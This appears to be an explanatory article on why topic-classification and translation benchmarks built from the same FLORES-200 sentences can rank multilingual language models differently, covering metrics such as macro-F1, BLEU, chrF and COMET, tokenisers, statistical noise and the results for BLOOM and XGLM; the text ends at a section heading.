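# Why classification and text-generation benchmarks can rank multilingual language models differently

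## Two kinds of test built from the same sentences

A multilingual language model is a computer program trained on text in many languages to predict how a text continues. People use these models to answer questions, sort documents and translate. Researchers compare them using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring a model's answers, and researchers rank the models by their scores.

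Two benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders, even when their sentences come from the same collection. Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) compared MiniLingua, a small model they had built for 13 European languages, with SmolLM2, a larger model from Hugging Face. MiniLingua was much better at translating out of English, scoring 0.681 against 0.496 on COMET, a model trained on human judgements to score translations. It was much worse at naming the topic of a sentence, getting 15% right against SmolLM2's 61%.

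According to the paper, MiniLingua lost points on topics largely because it did not put its answers in the required form, and SmolLM2 lost points on translation because it kept falling back into English. The paper also tested the base versions of both models, before the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For these versions, it scored the topic test by which label the model rated most probable instead of by the model's written answer. The order reversed on both tests, with SmolLM2 ahead on translation (0.367 to 0.343) and MiniLingua narrowly ahead on topics (24.8% to 24.0%). The base versions differ from the finished ones in training as well as in scoring, so these results can't show that scoring alone caused the reversal.

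### Choosing an answer and writing one

The topic test is a classification task, in which the model chooses one answer from a fixed list. Translation is a generation task, in which the model can write any string of words.

Researchers usually put both questions to a model as written prompts. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests in more than 200 languages, uses typical ones. Its topic prompt lists seven categories in English, gives the sentence and tells the model to return only the category, so a model can get full marks on topics in Yoruba without writing any Yoruba. Its translation prompt tells the model that it is a translation expert and should return only the translated sentence.

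Researchers can test classification without having the model write an answer. In *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that a model gave to the seven labels and counted the most probable label as its answer. Every answer is then a valid label, even if the model follows instructions badly. This method doesn't work for translation, because nobody can list all possible translations and compare their probabilities.

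Translation scores can also rise in one direction and fall in the other. To translate into English, a model has to understand the other language but write only English, which most models write best. Translating out of English also requires it to write the other language. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one small model, IBM's Granite 4 Micro, on different mixtures of machine-made text in low-resource languages (languages with little digital text to learn from). With a mixture that included a larger model's written-out reasoning, the average chrF++ score over 14 languages rose from 37.6 to 38.3 into English and fell from 20.0 to 18.2 out of English. chrF++ counts the character sequences, words and word pairs that a translation shares with a human one.

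Researchers also choose whether the prompt contains no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024), in *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, ran topic classification in 204 languages both ways. They limited the few-shot prompt to two examples for each of the seven topics, fourteen in total, so that it would fit into every model in every language. Pokharel and colleagues also used two examples per topic for classification, but only two in total for translation, so a "two-shot" prompt contains many more examples in the classification test than in the translation test.

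### Where the sentences come from

For Meta's *No Language Left Behind* project, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) built FLORES-200, a dataset for measuring translation between 204 languages. They started with 3,001 English sentences, averaging about 21 words, from 842 articles in Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professional translators, working into their native languages, translated nearly all of the material directly from English; for a few varieties of Arabic, they adapted the Modern Standard Arabic text. Independent reviewers then checked a sample, normally a fifth, and could send the work back if its quality score fell below 90%. For the 73 languages that went through the newest version of this procedure, the work took 119 days on average and 287 at most. The team published 997 sentences for development and 1,012 for testing, and kept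 the other 992 hidden.

In *SIB-200*, Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the published part into a topic test. Four native English speakers, all co-authors, sorted the 2,009 English sentences into 15 categories. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a sentence about the heart pumping blood, two chose science and two chose health. The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts.

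Removing sentences without a clear topic, along with categories that were too small or overlapped too much with others, left 1,004 sentences and seven topics: science/technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography. Each English label was then copied to all the translations of the same sentence, so nobody had to label the Wolof or Lao versions.

SIB-200 has 701 training sentences, 99 development sentences and 204 test sentences in every language. Of the test sentences, 51 are about science and technology, so a model that always gave that answer would get 25% right. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) scores models on the 701 training sentences instead of the test sentences. This gives steadier averages and is not a problem as long as nobody has trained the models on those sentences.

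*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reuses FLORES-200 to test reading comprehension, with 900 four-choice questions on 488 short passages in 122 language variants. It is also a classification task, but its wrong answers are designed to defeat keyword matching. A simple program that looked only at which words occur got 28% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

All three datasets depend on the translators. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to recheck the first 50 development sentences of FLORES+, the current edition of FLORES. The original team had not published the formula behind its 90% threshold, so Taguchi and colleagues wrote their own. Japanese scored 76%, Asante Twi 70%, South Azerbaijani 64% and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, 40%. A second formula, which counts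 errors per word, raised Asante Twi to 94% but left the others under 90%. The samples are small and each had a single judge, but the Jinghpaw result is hard to dismiss because the annotator accepted only one of the 50 sentences.

Such errors usually do less harm to the classification test, because a clumsy translation tends to keep its topic. A bad reference translation (the human translation against which a model's output is scored) distorts the score of every model that translates out of English. Some errors would damage both tests. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because of the traffic. The Jinghpaw version does not mention the police or the protest, and instead has somebody telling people to organise the houses that blocked the way, so any topic label chosen for the English sentence could be wrong for the Jinghpaw one.

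### One sentence in both tests

Pokharel and colleagues print a sample from SIB-200 that begins "The fission bomb works on the principle that it takes energy" and goes on to describe how a nucleus is assembled from many protons and neutrons. Its label is science/technology. A model given this sentence in Swahili could label it correctly by recognising just the words for bomb and proton, without understanding the grammar, because none of the other six topics is plausible.

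To translate the sentence, the model has to identify what is being put together and whether this requires or releases energy. A translation in which assembling the nucleus releases energy would get the physics wrong even though nearly all its words were right.

Results from Adelani and colleagues suggest that the individual words in a sentence reveal much about its topic. They trained a very simple classifier in each language, using only short word sequences or word fragments and no earlier knowledge of any language. It averaged 62.8%, while GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, averaged 48.7% from a prompt without examples. The comparison favours the classifier, which had 701 labelled sentences to learn from. XLM-R, which had already been trained on text in 100 languages, reached 75.9% with the same sentences, so knowledge of the language does help.

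One difficulty specific to translation is that the reference can contain information missing from the source sentence, as in another of the printed samples. The Indonesian sentence reads *Potro menerima perawatan untuk bahunya, tetapi mampu kembali ke permainan*, or in English, "Potro received treatment for his shoulder, but was able to return to the game." When a model translates into English, the reference is the original English sentence, which says that Potro received the treatment "at this point". The Indonesian translator left out those three words. A model can't guess them, so a faithful translation loses points.

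### Two changes at once

Researchers who compare the two tests generally score each with its customary metric. Pokharel and colleagues scored topic classification with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every topic equal weight. They scored translation with BLEU, computed with the standard program SacreBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the word sequences a translation shares with the reference. If a model comes first on topics and third on translation, both the task and the metric have changed, so the rankings alone don't show which caused the drop. The model may understand the language but write it poorly. It may also write well but in words that differ from the reference, and would have come first under another metric.

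Other pairings of the two tests have the same problem, whichever metrics the researchers choose:

| Study | Score for topics | Score for translation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokharel and colleagues | macro-F1 | SacreBLEU | into English |
| Aksenova and colleagues | accuracy | COMET | out of English |
| Devine and colleagues | accuracy | chrF++ | both |
| Beyene and colleagues | accuracy | chrF++ | both |

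One of the training mixtures in *Kakugo* consisted of requests about a given text, such as to summarise it or answer a question on it. Training on this mixture slightly raised the model's scores on SIB-200 (from 66.5% to 67.1%) and Belebele (from 41.8% to 43.1%), but lowered its chrF++ scores for translation into English (from 37.6 to 36.3) and out of it (from 20.0 to 18.1). This is weak evidence that the training improved reading and damaged writing, because the gain on SIB-200 amounts to about one more correct sentence per language, and chrF++ would also have dropped if the model had merely begun to phrase its translations more freely.

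The same doubt applies to comparisons between languages. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 classifies topics in Amharic about as well as in English, but its Amharic score drops sharply in translation. The report suggests that the cause may be tokenization, the way a model cuts text into pieces, which often works badly for scripts that are rare in its training data. That may well be right, but equally good translations can also get lower overlap scores in one language than in another, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the drop alone.

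To find out why the rankings differ, researchers have to change the task or the metric one at a time. They can score the same translations with two metrics, so that any change in the order of the models comes from the metric. They can also keep the metric and change the task, for instance by comparing accuracy on SIB-200 with accuracy on Belebele. They cannot try every combination of task and metric, because F1 needs labels to count and BLEU is of little use on a one-word answer.

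The shared sentences at least rule out differences in text as a cause of a changed ranking. Such differences can reverse a ranking even when the task, metric and language stay the same. Taguchi and colleagues took a translation model from the *No Language Left Behind* project and trained it further on Jinghpaw folktales and histories. Its BLEU score for translation into English rose from 2.29 to 12.95 on similar stories but fell from 13.95 to 5.48 on FLORES+. If SIB-200 had used stories and FLORES-200 news, the text would have been a third possible cause of a changed ranking.

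### Counting the agreement between two rankings

A ranking, in what follows, is a list of models in order of their score on one test, with one metric, over one set of languages. To say how far two rankings agree, statisticians often use Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Topics (macro-F1) | Translation (BLEU) |
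|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 24 |
| B | 0.74 | 27 |
| C | 0.71 | 15 |
| D | 0.60 | 18 |

The order on topics is A, B, C, D and the order on translation is B, A, D, C. Four models make six pairs. The rankings disagree about A and B, and about C and D. They agree about the other four pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D). Where there are no ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

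tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. A value near 0 means the rankings agree on about as many pairs as they disagree on.

Tau does not depend on where in the list a disagreement falls. It would be (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, if only A and B had changed places or if only C and D had, although only the first swap would change which model ranks first. Tau also does not depend on the size of a gap, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of twenty points.

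Both limits matter for the *MiniLingua* results. Aksenova and colleagues give scores on both tests for three instruction-tuned models, which are their own MiniLingua, SmolLM2 and Google's Gemma 3. (They left out the translation score of a fourth, EuroLLM, because its training data included part of FLORES.) From best to worst, the order on topics is SmolLM2, Gemma 3, MiniLingua, and on translation it is MiniLingua, SmolLM2, Gemma 3. Of the three pairs of models, only SmolLM2 and Gemma 3 are in the same order on both tests, which makes tau −0.33. Their translation scores are just 0.496 and 0.494, so a slightly different sample of sentences could have reversed their order on that test and made tau −1.

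## How F1 and SacreBLEU turn answers into a number

The simplest score for a classification task is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy can hide complete failure on a rare class, so many researchers report F1 instead. They calculate it for each class from two quantities. Precision is the share of the items a model put in a class that really belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging to the class that the model put there. A model could get perfect recall on sports by calling every sentence sports, but its precision would be terrible. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

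F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. With a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. Suppose a test has 80 items of class A and 20 of class B. One model always answers A. Another labels 64 of the As and 16 of the Bs correctly, but labels the other 16 As as B and the other four Bs as A.

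| | Always answers A | Gets 64 As and 16 Bs right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision on A | 80/100 = 0.80 | 64/68 = 0.94 |
| Recall on A | 80/80 = 1.00 | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| F1 on A | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Precision on B | no answers, counted as 0 | 16/32 = 0.50 |
| Recall on B | 0/20 = 0 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| F1 on B | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank models in opposite orders. If the model in the right-hand column got only 60 As right instead of 64, its accuracy would drop to 0.76, below that of the model that always answers A. Its macro-F1 would still be much higher, at 0.70 against 0.44.

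On SIB-200, a model that always answers "science/technology" gets 25% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.06, because its F1 is 0.40 on that topic and zero on the other six. Accuracy in one paper therefore can't be compared with macro-F1 in another, even when both papers test on the same sentences. Some papers also report micro-F1, which pools the counts from all classes before calculating F1. When a model gives exactly one label per item, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

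### Other measures called F1

Researchers also use the name F1 for scores that don't involve averaging over classes. In named entity recognition, a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Precision is the share of the marked names that are correct, and recall is the share of the real names that the model found. A name usually counts only if both its boundaries and its type are right. In "Maria Silva flew to New York", a model might mark "Maria Silva" as a person and "York" as a place. "York" earns no credit because the full name is "New York". One of the model's two marked names is therefore correct, and it has found one of the two real names, so its F1 is 0.5.

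In question answering, F1 often measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Treaty of Rome" and the model writes "Treaty of Rome in 1957", three of the model's five words match and no reference words are missing. Precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75, although the answer is right. Because this score depends on how the model words its answer, it is more like a translation score than like macro-F1 in topic classification.

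### How BLEU scores a translation

A sentence has many good translations, so a scoring program can't check whether the model produced the right one. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed measuring how closely a translation's wording matches that of professional translators. They wanted a cheap substitute for human judges, who could take months to evaluate a system.

BLEU counts sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length, the precision is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. Each sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, a translation consisting of "the" seven times would have a one-word precision of 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 2/7.

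Precision alone would reward very short translations. The two words "of the" would score perfectly against any reference containing that phrase. Recall would normally prevent this, but Papineni and colleagues wanted BLEU to work with several references at once, and a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. They added a brevity penalty (BP) instead. If c is the length of the translation and r the length of the reference, then

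BP = 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 to p4 are the precisions for the four lengths. A translation of eight words against a reference of ten has a brevity penalty of 0.78, so it loses 22% of its score. The formula gives a number between 0 and 1, which most papers multiply by 100.

Take the translation "the team won the last match today" and the reference "the team won the final match today":

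| Length of sequence | In the translation | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 | 6/7 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 | 4/6 |
| 3 words | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1. The product of the four precisions is 0.057, and its fourth root is 0.489, which gives a BLEU score of 48.9. Changing one word lowers the score by more than half because the word is in the middle of the sentence, so every longer sequence that contains it no longer matches. The change would not affect a topic classifier's score, since both sentences are plainly about sports.

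BLEU also does not distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. The translation "The team won the final match yesterday" gets the day wrong but still scores 80.9, because the wrong word comes at the end, where it belongs to only one word sequence of each length.

### Short sentences and smoothing

Now suppose another language expresses the same content in four words, perhaps by using word endings for "the" and the past tense. If a translation gets the second word wrong, three of its four words match, and so does one of its three word pairs. Neither three-word sequence matches, nor does the four-word sequence. Two of the precisions are therefore zero, so the product of all four is zero, and so is BLEU.

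Programs avoid this with smoothing, which replaces a count of zero with something small. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, describe seven methods. The choice matters a great deal for this four-word sentence:

| Smoothing | What it does | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | leaves the zeros | 0 |
| Floor | counts 0.1 of a match instead of zero | 18.8 |
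| Exponential (SacreBLEU's default) | counts half a match for the first zero, a quarter for the next | 35.4 |
| Add-one | adds one match and one sequence at each length above one word | 50.0 |

Published scores usually avoid the problem because they are corpus-level, meaning the program adds up the matches from all the sentences in a test before it calculates the precisions. If the model translates a second four-word sentence perfectly, the pooled precisions are 7/8, 4/6, 2/4 and 1/2, and BLEU is 61.8 without any smoothing. Over a whole test set, as Chen and Cherry point out, some four-word sequence is bound to match, and all seven methods give the same result. This assumes the translations are reasonably competent. For a model with very little ability in a language, the smoothing method may still determine whether the score is zero or slightly above it.

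Pooling doesn't remove the disadvantage of a compact language, though. One wrong word near the middle of a 21-word sentence, the average length in the English part of FLORES-200, leaves a BLEU score of 86.6. In a language that needs only 12 words for the same content (the same seven-to-four ratio), one wrong word would leave a score of 73.5. The error in the compact language might be only a wrong ending, but BLEU counts the whole word as wrong.

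### What SacreBLEU standardised

The BLEU formula relies on a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into units called tokens, to determine what counts as a word. Most tokenisers separate the full stop from "today." and some also split "rich-text" in two. Researchers used to tokenise text themselves, each in their own way, before running a BLEU script.

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output after processing the text in several common ways. For German into English, the same translations got 31.2, 31.7 or 33.0, depending on the method. Ignoring capital letters raised the highest score to 34.2. Researchers couldn't correct old scores by a fixed amount, because the method that gave the highest score for German into English gave the lowest for English into Russian. These differences were larger than many of the improvements that papers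 reported.

Post contrasted this with parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsing researchers had been able to compare F1 scores across papers for decades because they all used the same scoring program and settings file. SacreBLEU was meant to do the same for translation. Users give it untokenised text, and it splits the translation and the reference into tokens in the same way. It also downloads common test sets, so nobody can alter the references by accident.

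With each score, SacreBLEU prints a signature that records the settings, such as:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

This one means that the program used one reference per sentence, treated capital and small letters as different, split the text with the 13a tokeniser and applied exponential smoothing. "eff:no" means it kept all four sequence lengths in the formula, even any without a match. The number of references affects the score, as the tokeniser does. In one of Post's examples, a system translating English into Finnish scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

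Two scores with the same signature are comparable if they come from the same test set. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many authors still left out the signature or copied scores from older papers without knowing how their authors had tokenized the text. SacreBLEU has remained the standard, and even *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster way to calculate BLEU during training, recommends it for published results.

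### Languages written without spaces

The 13a tokeniser splits text mainly at spaces and punctuation. This works for English or German but not for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Burmese or Khmer, which don't put spaces between words. *EMMA-500* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes, in discussing word counts, that splitting at spaces turns an entire Chinese or Japanese clause into a single token. In BLEU, such a clause matches only if every character is the same as in the reference.

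In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, one set of Japanese translations scores 2.1 with the 13a tokeniser and 14.5 with MeCab, which finds the boundaries between Japanese words. SacreBLEU has special tokenisers for Japanese, Korean and Chinese (the Chinese one separates individual characters), but it can't detect the language. If the user specifies neither the target language nor a tokeniser, it uses 13a.

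For a long time, researchers used a different tokenizer for each language. *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used separate tokenizers for Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Burmese and Romanian, another for four South Asian languages, and SacreBLEU's default for the rest. This can be the best choice for each language, but it doesn't scale to 200 languages.

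*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced a common tokeniser for 101 languages. The tokeniser has a vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces learned from text in all 101 languages, and it treats spaces like any other character. BLEU calculated on these pieces is called spBLEU. SacreBLEU offers this tokeniser as flores101 and a later one, for FLORES-200, as flores200.

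The new tokeniser can change the order of models even when the translations stay the same. The same paper ranked seven systems that translate English into Chinese, once by spBLEU and once by BLEU with a tokeniser made for Chinese. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.71, so three of the 21 pairs of systems changed order. For Russian, tau was 0.52, and for Pashto the two rankings were identical. In each language, the same system ranked first under both scores.

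A shared tokeniser doesn't treat all languages alike either. According to *Toucan* (2024), which tests translation in African languages, the FLORES-101 tokeniser covers only 23 of the 43 languages in the paper's benchmark. A tokeniser tends to split words from a language it has not learned into small pieces, which can inflate BLEU. Suppose that only the ending of the second word in the four-word sentence is wrong, and that a tokeniser splits every word into a stem and an ending. Seven of the eight pieces now match, and BLEU rises from zero to 50.0 without any smoothing. *Toucan* therefore trained a new tokeniser on text from more than 1,000 sources.

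Within one language, these effects are usually modest as long as every model goes through the same tokeniser. They can matter more in an average over languages. Here are two invented models:

| | German | Japanese (MeCab) | Japanese (13a) | Average with MeCab | Average with 13a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26.0 | 14.4 | 2.2 | 20.2 | 14.1 |
| Model B | 27.0 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 14.4 |

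Model A scores higher in Japanese and Model B in German, whichever tokeniser the researchers use. But the 13a tokeniser shrinks all the Japanese scores so much that Model A's lead there barely affects the average, and Model B comes out ahead. Studies of translation into English, such as Pokharel and colleagues' study, avoid this problem because both the translations and the references are in English.

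### Scores based on characters, and learned metrics

chrF avoids most of the trouble with tokenisers by comparing sequences of one to six characters, normally without the spaces. It calculates a precision and a recall for each length, averages them over the six lengths, and combines the averages into another kind of F-score:

chrF = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

This version gives recall twice the weight of precision, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something. A wrong ending now spoils only the character sequences that overlap it. "The team won the last match today" scores 71.8 on chrF and 48.9 on BLEU.

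Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, added single words and word pairs to chrF's character sequences. Scores based on words alone had often been too low for translations that people rated highly, while chrF was perhaps slightly too generous. Leaving out the three-word and four-word sequences, on which BLEU depends heavily, made the scores follow human ratings more closely. chrF++ still requires text to be divided into words, so Popović used plain chrF for Chinese, where it is often unclear what counts as a word.

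These scores are not interchangeable. In the SacreBLEU documentation, one set of German translations scores 20.8 on BLEU, 52.0 on chrF and 49.0 on chrF++. The same chrF score may also mean different quality in different languages, because languages differ in word length and in how often they repeat the same endings.

A learned metric such as COMET uses a neural network to predict the score a human judge would give, rather than counting matches. The network takes the source sentence, the translation and usually the reference as input, and it can learn that "last match" and "final match" mean the same. Its scores depend on the network's version and the human judgements used to train it, so how well it works is less certain in languages with few such judgements. Some learned metrics, such as Google's MetricX, predict the amount of error instead, so lower scores are better.

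Laboratories haven't settled on one metric. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the reports that accompany new multilingual models and found that some give spBLEU for FLORES-200, some chrF and some COMET. So readers often can't rank two models from different laboratories, even though both were tested on the same benchmark.

### Floors and ceilings

A score of 20% on topic classification is very different from a BLEU score of 20. Random guessing among seven equally common topics gets about 14% right, so 20% is barely better than chance. A model that can't translate has a BLEU score near zero, whereas an online translation service scored 20.8 for English into German at the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation.

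One can correct accuracy for guessing by subtracting the 14% and dividing by the remaining 86%. A score of 70% then becomes 65%, and one of 20% becomes 7%. Most papers don't do this, so their averages over many languages include points from guessing in languages that a model can't read at all.

The 14% floor only holds if every answer is a valid label, as it is when researchers compare the probabilities of the seven topics. A model that has to write its answer may write "football" instead of the label "sports", which the scoring program marks wrong, so it can score below random guessing. A score near 14%, like MiniLingua's, therefore doesn't prove that a model understands nothing.

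Even professional translators score far below 100 on BLEU. Papineni and colleagues scored two human translations from Chinese against two references. The native English speaker got 25.7, and the other translator, a native speaker of neither language, got 19.3. Three commercial translation programs got between 5.3 and 9.3. Scores on topic classification can go much higher, although a perfect score is unlikely there too, because the human annotators of SIB-200 disagreed about many of the labels.

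In low-resource languages, models have similarly low scores. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark* reports that a multilingual translation model averaged 27.3 spBLEU between languages with the most training data and 1.6 between those with the least. If one model scores 1.6 in a language and another scores 1.2, the difference may come from a few lucky phrases. A difference between topic scores of 15% and 17% is no more meaningful. Neither test reliably ranks models in a language that none of them handles well, so the two rankings may disagree only by chance.

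### How much of a difference is luck

A different choice of test sentences would have given every model a slightly different score. For accuracy, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share of right answers and n the number of sentences. At 70% accuracy on the 204 test sentences of SIB-200, it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 204) = 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so it runs from roughly 64% to 76%. Macro-F1 tends to be noisier still, because a few sentences on a rare topic can move the score as much as many sentences on a common one.

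Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both models are tested on the same sentences. Suppose the first gets 143 right and the second 133, a lead of 4.9 points. If their errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points. But if the models differ on only 30 sentences, with the first alone right on 20 and the second alone right on 10, the standard error is 2.7 points. Even then, the lead is less than twice the standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

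BLEU has no such simple formula, so SacreBLEU uses bootstrap resampling. It draws 1,000 new test sets at random from the real one, with some sentences repeated and others left out, and measures how much the score varies. In an example from its documentation, a score of 22.7 on a test set of about 61,000 tokens has a 95% interval of 0.6 points in each direction. Pokharel and colleagues used 204 sentences per language for translation too, or about 4,300 words. With so little text, the interval should be closer to 2.3 points in each direction.

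Kreutzer and colleagues say that about 1,500 sentences are needed to rank closely matched translation systems. They also warn that a difference may be significant on one metric and not on another. In an example from the SacreBLEU documentation, an online translation service led a research system by 26.7 to 26.6 on BLEU and by 56.3 to 55.9 on chrF. The BLEU difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31), but the chrF difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

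Testing many languages also risks false positives. If two models are equally good and a researcher compares them separately in 204 languages, about ten of the comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. To compensate, researchers can require stronger evidence for each language or compare only the models' average scores.

An average over 204 languages seems to solve the problem, since it rests on 41,616 answers. If those answers were all independent, the standard error would fall from 3.2 points to 0.22. But SIB-200 has the same 204 sentences in every language, and a sentence that is hard to classify in Swahili is probably hard in Finnish too. If r is the correlation between the results in any two languages and L the number of languages, then

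standard error of the average = 3.2 × √(r + (1 − r) / L)

If the correlation were 0.25, an illustrative value, the standard error for 204 languages would be 1.6 points, seven times what it would be if the answers were independent. Adding more languages would hardly reduce it, so a substantial reduction would require new sentences.

Some of this shared error cancels out when researchers compare two models, because a sentence that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The error remains when the models handle a sentence differently. For example, the sentence about the heart pumping blood split the annotators evenly but has the same official label in every language, so a model that consistently chooses the other topic could be marked wrong 204 times.

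## BLOOM, BLOOMZ and XGLM in 204 languages

In January 2025, Pokharel and colleagues published results for 14 models on topic classification in 204 languages and on translation from 203 languages into English. The models belong to three families whose developers had listed the training languages, so the researchers could separate seen languages (those on a model's list) from unseen ones. Newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have since overtaken all three families.

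| Family | Maker | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Training text | Listed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | Meta | 0.56, 1.7, 2.9, 7.5 | 500 billion tokens | 30, from 15 language families |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | 0.56, 1.1, 1.7, 3, 7.1 | 341 billion tokens | 46, from 8 language families |
| BLOOMZ | BigScience | as BLOOM | as BLOOM, plus instruction tuning | as BLOOM |

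Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM on another 13 billion tokens of written tasks and their answers, a step called instruction tuning, which they describe in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*.

Every model ran on both tests twice, once without examples and once with two. With 204 sentences per language, that makes (41,616 + 41,412) × 14 × 2 = 2,324,784 answers.

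### What size and examples changed

XGLM clearly led on topic classification in seen languages. In translation, the two examples helped BLOOM considerably in its seen languages but made XGLM worse. The first result compares scores and the second compares the effect of examples, so together they don't show a clean reversal in ranking. Still, someone choosing between the two model families could easily have preferred one after the classification test and the other after the translation test.

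Model size also seemed to matter differently. Without examples, the topic scores stayed almost flat from the smallest models to the largest, and the BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters did worse than the one half its size. With examples, larger models did better on topics in nearly every case. In translation, Pokharel and colleagues saw little or no improvement with size, except for XGLM in seen languages without examples. (They treated BLOOMZ separately.)

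They summarised these trends by fitting a straight line to each set of average scores and reporting its slope, after dividing BLEU by 100 so that both scores ran from 0 to 1:

| | No examples, seen | No examples, unseen | Two-shot, seen | Two-shot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, topics | 0.0145 | 0.0071 | 0.0294 | −0.0050 |
| BLOOM, topics | 0.0002 | −0.0038 | 0.0561 | 0.0419 |
| BLOOMZ, topics | 0.0254 | 0.0126 | 0.0718 | 0.0502 |
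| XGLM, translation | 0.0254 | 0.0041 | 0.0054 | 0.0028 |
| BLOOM, translation | 0.0101 | 0.0066 | 0.0154 | 0.0098 |

Even taken at face value, the table doesn't show that topic scores always benefit more from model size than translation scores do. For XGLM and BLOOM, the topic slope is higher in three of four comparisons when the prompt contains examples, but the translation slope is higher in three of four when it doesn't.

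### Slopes in different units

Dividing BLEU by 100 doesn't put it in the same unit as F1. A model that improves from guessing topics to getting nearly all of them right can cover most of the F1 scale, whereas even professional translators score far below 100 on BLEU. A small slope for translation may therefore represent a large improvement.

For example, BLOOM's two-shot slope in seen languages is 0.0154, but the paper doesn't give the unit of model size behind its slopes. If the unit is a billion parameters, as on the axes of the paper's graphs, the gain from the smallest BLOOM to the largest is about 10 BLEU points. If it is one step up the list of five sizes, the gain is about 6 points. Either would be a substantial improvement for a translation system.

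One way to compare the slopes more fairly is to divide each by the typical spread of the scores. The spread can be worked out from a companion study of the same models and tests, Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel (2024), in *Beyond Data Quantity*. They tried to predict each model's scores and reported how well they did, using the mean squared error (MSE) and R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction explains. Because R² is 1 − MSE / variance,

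variance = MSE / (1 − R²)

For BLOOM's two-shot translations, the best prediction had an MSE of 6.322 and an R² of 0.866. The variance is therefore about 47, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 6.9 BLEU points. A slope of 1.54 BLEU points is 0.22 standard deviations. The same calculation for the other slopes in seen languages gives:

| | Topics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM, no examples | 0.10 | 0.43 |
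| BLOOM, no examples | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| XGLM, two-shot | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM, two-shot | 0.27 | 0.22 |

On this scale, model size helps translation much more than topic classification without examples, and helps both about equally with examples. The calculation is rough because the spread covers both seen and unseen languages, so it partly reflects the distance between those two groups. Still, it shows that the claim that larger models hardly improve in translation depends heavily on dividing by 100.

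Comparisons within one task don't have this problem. When the prompt included examples, BLOOM's topic slope in seen languages rose from almost zero to 0.0561, and XGLM's translation slope fell from 0.0254 to 0.0054. Both changes reflect real differences in how the models responded to the prompts, although a "two-shot" topic prompt had fourteen examples and a translation prompt had two. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that translation may have needed more examples.

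### Which languages count as seen

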